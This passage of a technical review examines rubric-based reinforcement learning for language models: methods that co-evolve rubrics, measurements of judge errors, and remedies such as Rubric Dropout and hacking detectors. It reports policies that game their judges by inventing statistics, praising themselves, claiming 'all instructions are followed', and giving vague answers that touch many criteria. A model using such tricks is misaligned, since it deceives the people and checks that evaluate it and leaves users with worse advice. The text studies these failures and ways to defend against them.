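Suppose the better response to the hypertension question gives a daily limit for salt and says when to see a doctor, while the worse one only recommends a healthy lifestyle. With three rubrics instead of eight, the rewards might be:

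| Main emphasis of the rubric | Score of better response | Score of worse response | Margin | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and helpful advice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| A salt limit and when to see a doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | +1.28 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −1.16 |

GRPO makes the second rubric more likely, although the first gives both responses higher scores. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 matter only when some rubrics are invalid, since GRPO otherwise cancels them. To earn the same reward as a valid rubric, an invalid one needs a margin about 0.43 larger.

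Li, Xin and colleagues derive this reward by treating the rubric as a hidden explanation for a preference. They model the probability that the better response is preferred as $\sigma(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivation gives the logarithm of this probability as the reward, but they use the margin $J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)$ instead. The two rewards rank rubrics in the same order and are nearly linearly related over the small range of possible margins.

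### Making pairs without people

The method needs to know which response in a pair is better. Li, Xin and colleagues propose three ways to decide this without human labels:

- Temporal contrast pairs a current response with one that the policy wrote 20 to 100 policy steps earlier, and treats the current one as better.
- The inferred-question method has the model guess which question a response answers, then write a response to the guessed question. The original response counts as better because the new one may have drifted off topic.
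- The rubric-conditioned method has the policy write one response with a rubric in its prompt and another without, and treats the first as better.

The paper describes a random mixture of all three as the default, but its main result comes from a run that used temporal contrast alone. The mixture did worse, averaging 67.8% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for temporal contrast alone.

### What the averages contain

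Li, Xin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards for 500 policy steps each. The table also gives each reward's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a static test of whether it can pick out the better response:

| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | Average of twelve benchmarks | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3% | 42.2% |
| Rubrics prompted from the same 8B model | 26.2% | 67.5% | 45.9% |
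| Rubrics prompted from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 45.5% |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% | 28.3% |

The scalar reward model was by far the most accurate on the static test but produced the worst policy. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization. In the RLCF experiments, the Skywork reward model did better than checklists on AlpacaEval, perhaps because training on fixed pairs gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

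EvoLM's lead over prompted rubrics is weak evidence that it does better on open-ended tasks. Eleven of the twelve benchmarks have answers or constraints that a program can check. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark, both kinds of prompted rubrics did better than EvoLM.

Two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, account for the whole lead. Without them, EvoLM and the prompted rubrics from the 8B model and GPT-4.1 all average between 67.6% and 67.9%.

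The trained generator wrote somewhat better rubrics for health questions, which were not a focus of its training. With its rubrics, the small judge agreed with physicians' rubrics on 58.4% of HealthBench comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement was 53.0% with the untrained generator's rubrics and 52.5% with GPT-4.1's.

Training also made the criteria more specific. The share that contained a specific value, such as a number or formula, rose from 6.9% at step 100 to 19.3% at step 1,000. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the final rubric put 80% of the weight on giving the correct area of 144. Such a rubric is an answer key written by the model, so if the model miscalculated the answer, the rubric would reward wrong responses. Training was only partly responsible for this criterion, because the generator's instructions recommend such criteria,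 with a weight of about 0.8, and the rubric already had one at step 100.

Specific values are harder to find for a request for emotional support. The final rubric for that request gave 60% of the weight to a criterion about coping strategies, with examples such as grounding techniques and professional help. A response could meet that criterion by listing the examples.

### EvoLM's ablations

Li, Xin and colleagues varied most parts of the method:

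| Version | Average of twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Main version | 69.3% |
| Generator trained first, then frozen | 68.0% to 68.3% |
| Switching phases every 2 steps | 67.9% |
| Switching phases every 100 steps | 68.7% |
| Separate models as policy and generator | 69.3% |
| Judge with 0.6 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 66.5% |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters | 69.0% |
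| Five small judges | 66.2% to 67.7% |
| Reward for the right ranking only, no margin or format | 69.5% |
| Margin without the format reward | 66.9% |

Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, and that a small judge is enough because the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. But several of these changes shift the average by as much as the 1.8-point gain over prompted rubrics, and the effect of judge size follows no clear pattern. HumanEval+ scores alone ranged from 71.9% to 88.8% across the four reward designs. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell real effects from chance.

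The version rewarded only for the right ranking had the highest average, even though the paper calls the format reward essential and just 23% of that version's rubrics were valid by the end of training. The average evidently depends little on rubric quality, so it is a poor measure of whether the generator learned anything useful.

The benefit also varied between models. Training the generator raised the average by 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 0.1 for OLMo-3-7B.

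### When later responses are worse

Temporal contrast assumes that the policy improves during training, so that a response from step 300 is usually better than one from step 250. Errors from occasional misordered pairs should partly cancel out over many prompts if their causes are unrelated, but if the policy is drifting towards a flaw, the errors are all in the same direction.

Suppose the policy has started to support its health advice with invented statistics, but its current response is otherwise as good as the earlier one. A rubric that credits figures from studies might score the current response 1.0 and the earlier one 0.4, and receive a reward of 0.72. A rubric that penalises unsupported figures might score them 0.2 and 0.9, and receive −0.19. The generator learns to write rubrics that credit figures, so the next policy phase rewards the policy for inventing more of them. The next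 rubric phase then treats the new responses as better, and the cycle repeats.

EvoLM's generator reads only the prompt, so it can't write criteria about the quirks of a particular response. But if a drift affects many prompts, the generator could still learn a general habit from it, such as asking for statistics in answers to health questions.

The rubric-conditioned pairs have a similar weakness, because the response that follows the rubric counts as the better one even if the rubric rewards something harmful. Inferred-question pairs are safer because they don't depend on the policy's direction, but they mainly teach the generator to check whether a response is on topic.

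The low AlpacaEval score could be due to drift, or to specific, checkable criteria being less useful in open-ended writing. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Screening, consensus and memory in EvoRubric

Guan and colleagues don't assume that later responses are better. In EvoRubric, one model is again both policy and rubric generator, but the generator also reads the responses. For each prompt:

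1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. The generator reads them, along with a fixed base rubric and criteria remembered from earlier visits to the prompt, and writes four sets of new criteria.
3. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that contain errors, repeat the base rubric, can't be measured, or make unjustified demands about length or style.
4. GPT-OSS-120B judges the responses against the remaining criteria.
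5. The set that agrees best with the others can add criteria to the prompt's memory, which holds at most ten. Criteria that every response satisfies leave the memory.

Leaving aside penalties for long or repetitive output, a set of criteria earns

$$R = v\,\max(0,\rho) + v + v\,d$$

where $v$ is the share of its criteria that pass the screening and $d$ is the share of those that separate the responses. The correlation $\rho$ compares the set's scores for the eight responses with the average scores from the other sets. If three of four criteria pass, two of the three separate the responses, and the correlation is 0.6, the reward is 0.45 + 0.75 + 0.50, or 1.70.

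The policy's reward always includes its score on the base rubric, so new criteria can't completely replace the original ones. But as with majority voting, a mistake that all four sets share can raise their agreement, and the screening model may make the same mistake.

In the audits, three annotators examined the remembered criteria for 20 medical prompts and found drift. Without screening, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the training data to 39% after the fourth. With screening by the frozen model, it rose only from 1.1% to 5.1%.

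Guan and colleagues trained each policy three times and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate it, so the judge during training and the independent judge came from different model families. The table gives averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| New criteria from a frozen generator | 53.2 | 59.1 |
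| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

This is better evidence for open-ended tasks than EvoLM's averages. Removing the generator's own training lowered the 8B model's HealthBench score from 45.1 to 41.6, so the benefit did not come only from reading the responses. Without screening, the score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, fell to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

Human judgements were more mixed. On 50 medical prompts, annotators preferred EvoRubric's response 42% of the time and the frozen generator's 28% of the time, with the rest ties. They tended to rate EvoRubric's responses as more concise and relevant, but the frozen generator's as more complete. The two were almost equal on factual correctness.

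### Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found that EvoLM's fixed schedule doesn't keep rewards informative. They trained Qwen3-8B with 50-step phases and checked the same 100 prompts during training. The share of groups with identical rewards was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

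Ties can occur because the responses are too similar or because the rubric doesn't separate different responses. Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution (RACE) measures the variety of wording and meaning in each group of responses to distinguish these cases. It leaves all tied groups out of the policy update, but stores those with varied responses for training the rubric generator. Generator training starts when many groups have high, nearly identical scores, and ends when the generator stops improving.

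From each stored group, RACE takes the responses that the old rubric scored highest and lowest. It then rewards new rubrics for the margin $m$ between them:

$$R(r) = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ is the margin under the old rubric. If two responses scored 0.82 and 0.80 under the old rubric, a new rubric that scores them 0.80 and 0.60 gets the maximum of 1. A new rubric that reverses their order by the same amount gets −1.

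This reward doesn't favour recent responses, but it depends on a ranking produced by a rubric that has just failed. A score difference of 0.02 may be noise. If all eight scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses the "better" response, and the generator then learns to write rubrics that support an arbitrary ranking.

RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, and EvoLM averaged 71.3%. All eight have checkable answers, so this doesn't show that RACE helps with essays or advice. The other methods' scores are identical to those published with EvoLM, which suggests that Chen and colleagues did not rerun those methods.

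The ablations support the diagnosis better. With fixed 50-step phases, the average fell to 71.3%, and including the uninformative groups in policy updates lowered it to 70.8%. With RACE, about 24.5% of groups still had identical rewards, but the share did not keep rising.

### Making criteria harder or easier

CoCA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adjusts the difficulty of existing criteria. The policy writes four responses from the prompt alone and four from the prompt and the rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2 then makes a criterion stricter if all eight responses pass it, or easier if none do. For the hypertension question, "recommends regular exercise" might become "says how much exercise to do each week".

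Responses that the policy writes while seeing the rubric also show which criteria it could meet with guidance. If one of these responses meets all of those criteria and clearly scores higher than the best response written without the rubric, CoCA trains the policy to reproduce the improvement without seeing the rubric.

The rewritten criteria apply only to the current responses. When the prompt comes up again, CoCA starts from the original rubric, so errors from revisions can't accumulate. However, any mistakes in the original rubric return every time.

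CoCA averaged 61.9 on the seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, 66.4 with Qwen3-8B and 56.1 with Gemma 3 4B, between 1.0 and 2.4 points above online updating. When three other judges scored the medical benchmarks, CoCA was still 2.7 to 4.0 points ahead of fixed rubrics. Rewriting criteria without the other parts of CoCA raised Qwen3-8B's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 41.9 to 46.3 but lowered its LLMEval-Med score from 49.9 to 48.7, while the full method improved both.

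### Revising the whole reward system

Better criteria don't help much if the scoring rule barely penalises a serious fault. Li, Chen and colleagues scored 20 writing responses that contained reward-hacking patterns such as invented authorities. The responses averaged 0.958 under a checklist, 0.709 under continuous scoring and 0.423 under a rule that subtracts points for flaws.

EvoRS therefore lets GPT-5.4 change the criteria, the scoring rules and how they combine. Every five training steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their rewards, identifies a likely problem and proposes several revisions. The program tests each revision on the same stored responses and adopts one only if it corrects the problem while preserving useful rewards elsewhere.

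| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Writing quality | Writing responses with hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay responses with hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's rubric method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The quality scores are averages from three judges, and EvoRS ranked first with each. Its gain is small in writing but substantial in roleplay. When GPT-5.4 could change only the criteria, the roleplay score fell to 61.2.

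Li, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy with EvoRS's final reward system from the start. The new policy scored 60.6 in roleplay, slightly below the untrained policy. This is the clearest evidence that the reward has to change during training, since a reward system suited to the end of training worked poorly at the beginning.

### Labels and stronger models

Some related methods avoid drift by relying on labels. Rubric-ARM (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the rubric generator and the judge, using labelled preference pairs. RLCER (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to both solve problems and write rubrics, and uses an answer key to select criteria whose satisfaction correlates with correct final answers. It would therefore reject a criterion rewarding a flaw that makes answers wrong, even if that flaw became common.

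| Method | What training changes | Outside labels | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Policy and generator | None | None |
| RACE | Policy and generator | None | None |
| EvoRubric | Policy and generator | None in the main version | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
| CoCA | Policy | Physicians' rubrics for the medical runs | DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge and rewriter |
| EvoRS | Policy | No preference labels or answer keys | GPT-5.4 to revise the reward, Qwen3.5-27B as judge |
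| RLCER | Policy and generator | Correct answers | None required |
| Rubric-ARM | Generator and judge | Preference pairs | None required |

In Li, Xin and colleagues' comparison, EvoLM averaged 69.3%, Rubric-ARM 67.5% and RLCER 66.7%. But they trained RLCER only on maths prompts and used Rubric-ARM's published generator and judge without further training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a generator trained without labels can match one trained with labels.

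## How training exploits a judge's errors

Revising a rubric during training can keep its criteria informative, but a criterion is useful only if the judge applies it correctly. In the four-response example used to explain the weighted sum, response B claims that a supplement cures hypertension, so it should fail the pitfall criterion, which has a weight of 0.9. Suppose the judge passes it by mistake:

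| Response | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.897 | +0.68 | 0.897 | +0.53 |
| B | 0.448 | −1.41 | 0.759 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.655 | −0.44 | 0.655 | −1.31 |
| D | 1.0 | +1.17 | 1.0 | +1.31 |

The judge graded C correctly, but C now has the lowest score in the group, so the update pushes the policy away from C more strongly than from the response with the false cure.

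One such mistake does little harm, but the results of Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors with a common pattern do much more. Suppose the judge misses the false claim whenever a response words it as "many people find that magnesium reverses high blood pressure". Responses with that wording then get extra reward in every group where they appear, so GRPO makes the wording more common and the judge makes the mistake more often.

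### A weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the training judge's errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three independent judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training.

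To choose the training judges, they compared several candidates with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained policy. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the candidate passed a criterion that the panel failed:

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
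| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular model, as their main judge. Almost all of the Qwen model's errors favour the policy. Goel and colleagues used a Qwen3 model of the same size to grade research plans, which may help explain why their training scores eventually diverged from Claude's.

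Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the training judge and the panel grade the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. They then looked only at criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c\, \mathbb{1}[\text{all three panel judges reject } c]}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

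Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the training judge credits at checkpoint $t$ but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.9, and the panel rejects only the last. The exploitation rate is then 0.9/2.6, or 35%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong by the panel's standards rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The better judge greatly reduced the problem, but roughly a fifth of its new credits were still wrong by the same standards.

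The exploitation rate is easy to overinterpret because it includes only the criteria that a judge starts to credit, not those it stops crediting. A judge with random errors will switch some verdicts from no to yes at every checkpoint, even if the policy has stopped changing. Once real progress slows, these switches make up a larger share of the new credits, so part of the rise in the rate could be noise. But noise wouldn't make the training judge's scores keep rising while the panel's scores stalled, as they did with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 after 250 steps, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

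Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these policies higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provides a check with different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. These are the scores of the two medical runs on 1,000 conversations:

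| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues say 25%, but their scores give 19%). It still finished well above the untrained model, so a weak judge can be useful for a while. There was only one run for each judge, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints aren't reliable.

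### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. They used language models to describe and sort the errors, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
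| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Explains how to measure blood pressure at home and how often | Explains how to use the cuff, but not how often |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Tells the user to ask a doctor before taking supplements | "Supplements aren't right for everyone." |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Gives a daily limit for salt | "Keep an eye on your salt intake." |

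All three mistakes reward a policy for mentioning many things briefly. A response that mentions cuffs, supplements and salt in three vague sentences could pass all three criteria without giving the user anything to act on.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses belong to rubric judging in general, not to one model. The similarity is less surprising because both judges used the same instructions and rubrics, and the same models classified their errors.

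Better rubrics could prevent some of the mistakes. In 32.9% of all cases, a criterion joined two conditions and the response met only one. Rubricon's rule that each criterion should test a single requirement would remove many of these mistakes, but it would make the rubric longer. It would not stop a judge from accepting "keep an eye on your salt" as a daily limit.

A more basic problem is that a very small judge's verdicts can depend too little on the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write two responses for each of 493 HealthBench criteria, one satisfying the criterion and one violating it. As the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the expected opposite verdicts for only 37.7% of the pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion's meaning and kept the response fixed, the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses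 and 32.2% for another. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the altered texts, so some pairs may not have been true opposites. Even so, methods such as EvoLM, whose judge has 1.7 billion parameters, may have the same problem.

### Detecting the problem without a panel

Three frontier judges are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measurement that needs only the policy and the rubrics, the *self-internalization gap*. It works like this:

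1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 test questions.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each response with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the log-probability of the same response again.
4. Subtract the first number from the second, and average over all the responses.

In symbols, for $n$ responses $y_j$ to prompts $x_j$ with rubrics $C_j$,

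$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(y_j \mid x_j) - \ell(y_j \mid x_j, C_j)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If it is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy has learned to write, from the question alone, much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

The method works because a policy gives far better answers, by the panel's standards, when the rubric is in its prompt. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The rubric-guided answers are therefore a good target. Real improvement should bring the answers the policy gives without the rubric closer to them, unlike tricks that only raise the training judge's scores.

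In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off can easily correlate this highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's had been falling for a while. Mahmoud and colleagues also rule out length as the explanation. The medical responses grew 4.1 times longer with the weak judge and 2.8 times longer with the strong one, but only the strong judge's run kept closing the gap.

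Using the gap to choose when to stop training had a modest practical benefit. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13 points below the panel's best checkpoint on a 100-point scale. The checkpoint that the training judge rated highest scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the panel's best.

The gap between the policy's answers and the rubric-guided answers can't reveal a bad rubric. If one criterion wrongly requires sea salt as a healthy replacement for table salt, the rubric-guided answers will tend to recommend sea salt, and a policy that learns to do the same will close the gap.

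### Planting known biases in a judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which bias a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they know both, because they plant the bias themselves. One judge scores the response against the rubric. Another checks for a chosen feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

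$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise, and the bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the biased reward, and the clean reward measures whether its answers are still improving.

The researchers tried four features: particular words, blessings and similar warm phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They trained on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. To avoid relying on one choice of thresholds, they tried twelve combinations and used the most common result.

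Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The starting point ranged from step 68 to step 478:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
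| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of the successful responses and 30% of the others praised themselves, the odds of self-praise would be 0.25 and 0.43, for a ratio of 0.58. On both sets of tasks, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. This makes sense because, when a feature tends to appear in poor answers, a response that earns the bonus for it also tends to lose reward for being a poor answer.

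This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which probably matters. The policy never exploited warm phrases on VerInstruct or the three-part structure on HealthBench, and Wang and colleagues suspect that both were too rare for it to find. GRPO can't reinforce a feature that no response in a group has. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is about predicting, before reinforcement learning begins, which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find.

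After hacking began, the prevalence of most features rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part structure spread much more slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the structure spread, which suggests that the policy's ability limited that speed.

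Hacking reduced the policies' performance. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. It scored 44.4 after training with the bonus for particular words, 43.2 with the bonus for warm phrases, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. A planted bonus is cruder than a real judge's biases, which are usually smaller and overlap, so these drops shouldn't be taken as typical of training with a language model as judge.

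#### Reading the training logs

Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that looks for hacking in ordinary training logs. The agent can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, and writes short programs to measure how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the training step at which the feature's frequency began to rise sharply.

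The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 33 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning at 16 points in training and judged each point separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A monitor needs to compare responses over time because a warm closing phrase becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all of them.

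All six logs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms. A policy that learns to recommend a doctor more often also raises its score by changing its habits, and the agent would have to recognise this change as an improvement rather than hacking.

### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes varying the target by leaving out a random selection of criteria each time. The name comes from dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely too much on any one unit.

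For each prompt, the training program draws a mask $m$ with a 1 for every criterion it keeps and a 0 for every one it drops. It always keeps at least three. The reward is the usual weighted share of the remaining criteria:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

All the responses in a group share the same mask. With separate masks, a response could win just because its mask dropped a criterion that the response failed. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

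Dropout doesn't make a trick unprofitable on average. If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped, a response's expected lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, shrinks by the same factor of $1-f$ whether the lead comes from a trick or from better advice. The difference is in the noise. Write $\delta_k$ for the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If the program drops each criterion independently, the variance of the lead is

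$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

Two responses can each lead their group by 1.0 under the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of ten. With $f = 0.5$, both have an expected lead of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and only 0.16 for the second, so the signal in favour of broad improvement is steadier. Yang and colleagues present this as an unproven intuition about why dropout might help.

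To measure hacking, they trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to prompts from other benchmarks. In the medical run without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then the science responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

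A judge that is always too strict by the same amount could not produce this divergence. The judge might instead be penalizing a feature that becomes more common during training, but the empty lists make that unlikely.

This table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
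| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly convincing, but the medical ones are within ordinary variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical setting, the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout. The second run averaged 23.1, about 3 points below the first and no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the 8-billion-parameter medical policy slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

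Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, and dropping one leaves the others. With two duplicates and $f = 0.5$, independent dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so it removes both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. The largest gain comes from the setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

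Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped. The best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5, about 10 points above the average score late in training with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping at the right time than by using dropout, which is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

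### Criteria against known tricks

A more direct remedy is to add a criterion that forbids the trick. He, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvancedIF* that, in early experiments with Llama 4 Maverick, the policy started adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which often misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off. The prescriptive criteria for Kimi K2 and the extra criterion in RLCF serve the same purpose.

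How much such a criterion helps depends on the scoring rule. In a weighted sum with seven equal criteria, a response that praises itself loses one seventh of its reward, but it may gain more than that if the praise misleads the judge about the other six. He and colleagues instead give a reward of 1 only if the response meets every criterion, and 0 otherwise, so a response that praises itself gets no reward if the judge notices. But one wrong verdict can also reduce a good response's reward to 0. With seven criteria and a judge that is right 95% of the time on each, all seven verdicts are correct only about 70% of the time.

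He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison of responses with and without them. They had also trained the judge on thousands of verdicts from experts, which they say made it harder to fool. The method still needs human labels, since experts also wrote the 20,000 to 30,000 rubrics used to train the rubric generator.

Fixed criteria cover only tricks that someone has already seen. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins. Neither approach corrects a judge that misreads a sound criterion.

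### When the same judge trains and evaluates

When the same judge scores the policy during training and evaluation, as in the HealthBench experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and in Compute as Teacher, part of the measured gain may come from the policy exploiting that judge's errors.

Yang and colleagues' results show how large that part can be. After 600 steps, both of their judges graded the same responses from the 8-billion-parameter policies:

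| Policy | Criteria passed by GPT-4o-mini | Criteria passed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 87.1% | 52.3% |
| Science, no dropout | 89.5% | 46.0% |
| Science, 50% dropout | 88.3% | 53.4% |

In both subjects, the training judge slightly preferred the policy that the independent judge rated worse. Evaluating with the training judge therefore reversed the ranking instead of inflating every method's score equally, which would have left the comparison fair. The same could happen in any study that compares two rewards with the training judge, particularly if one reward is easier to exploit.

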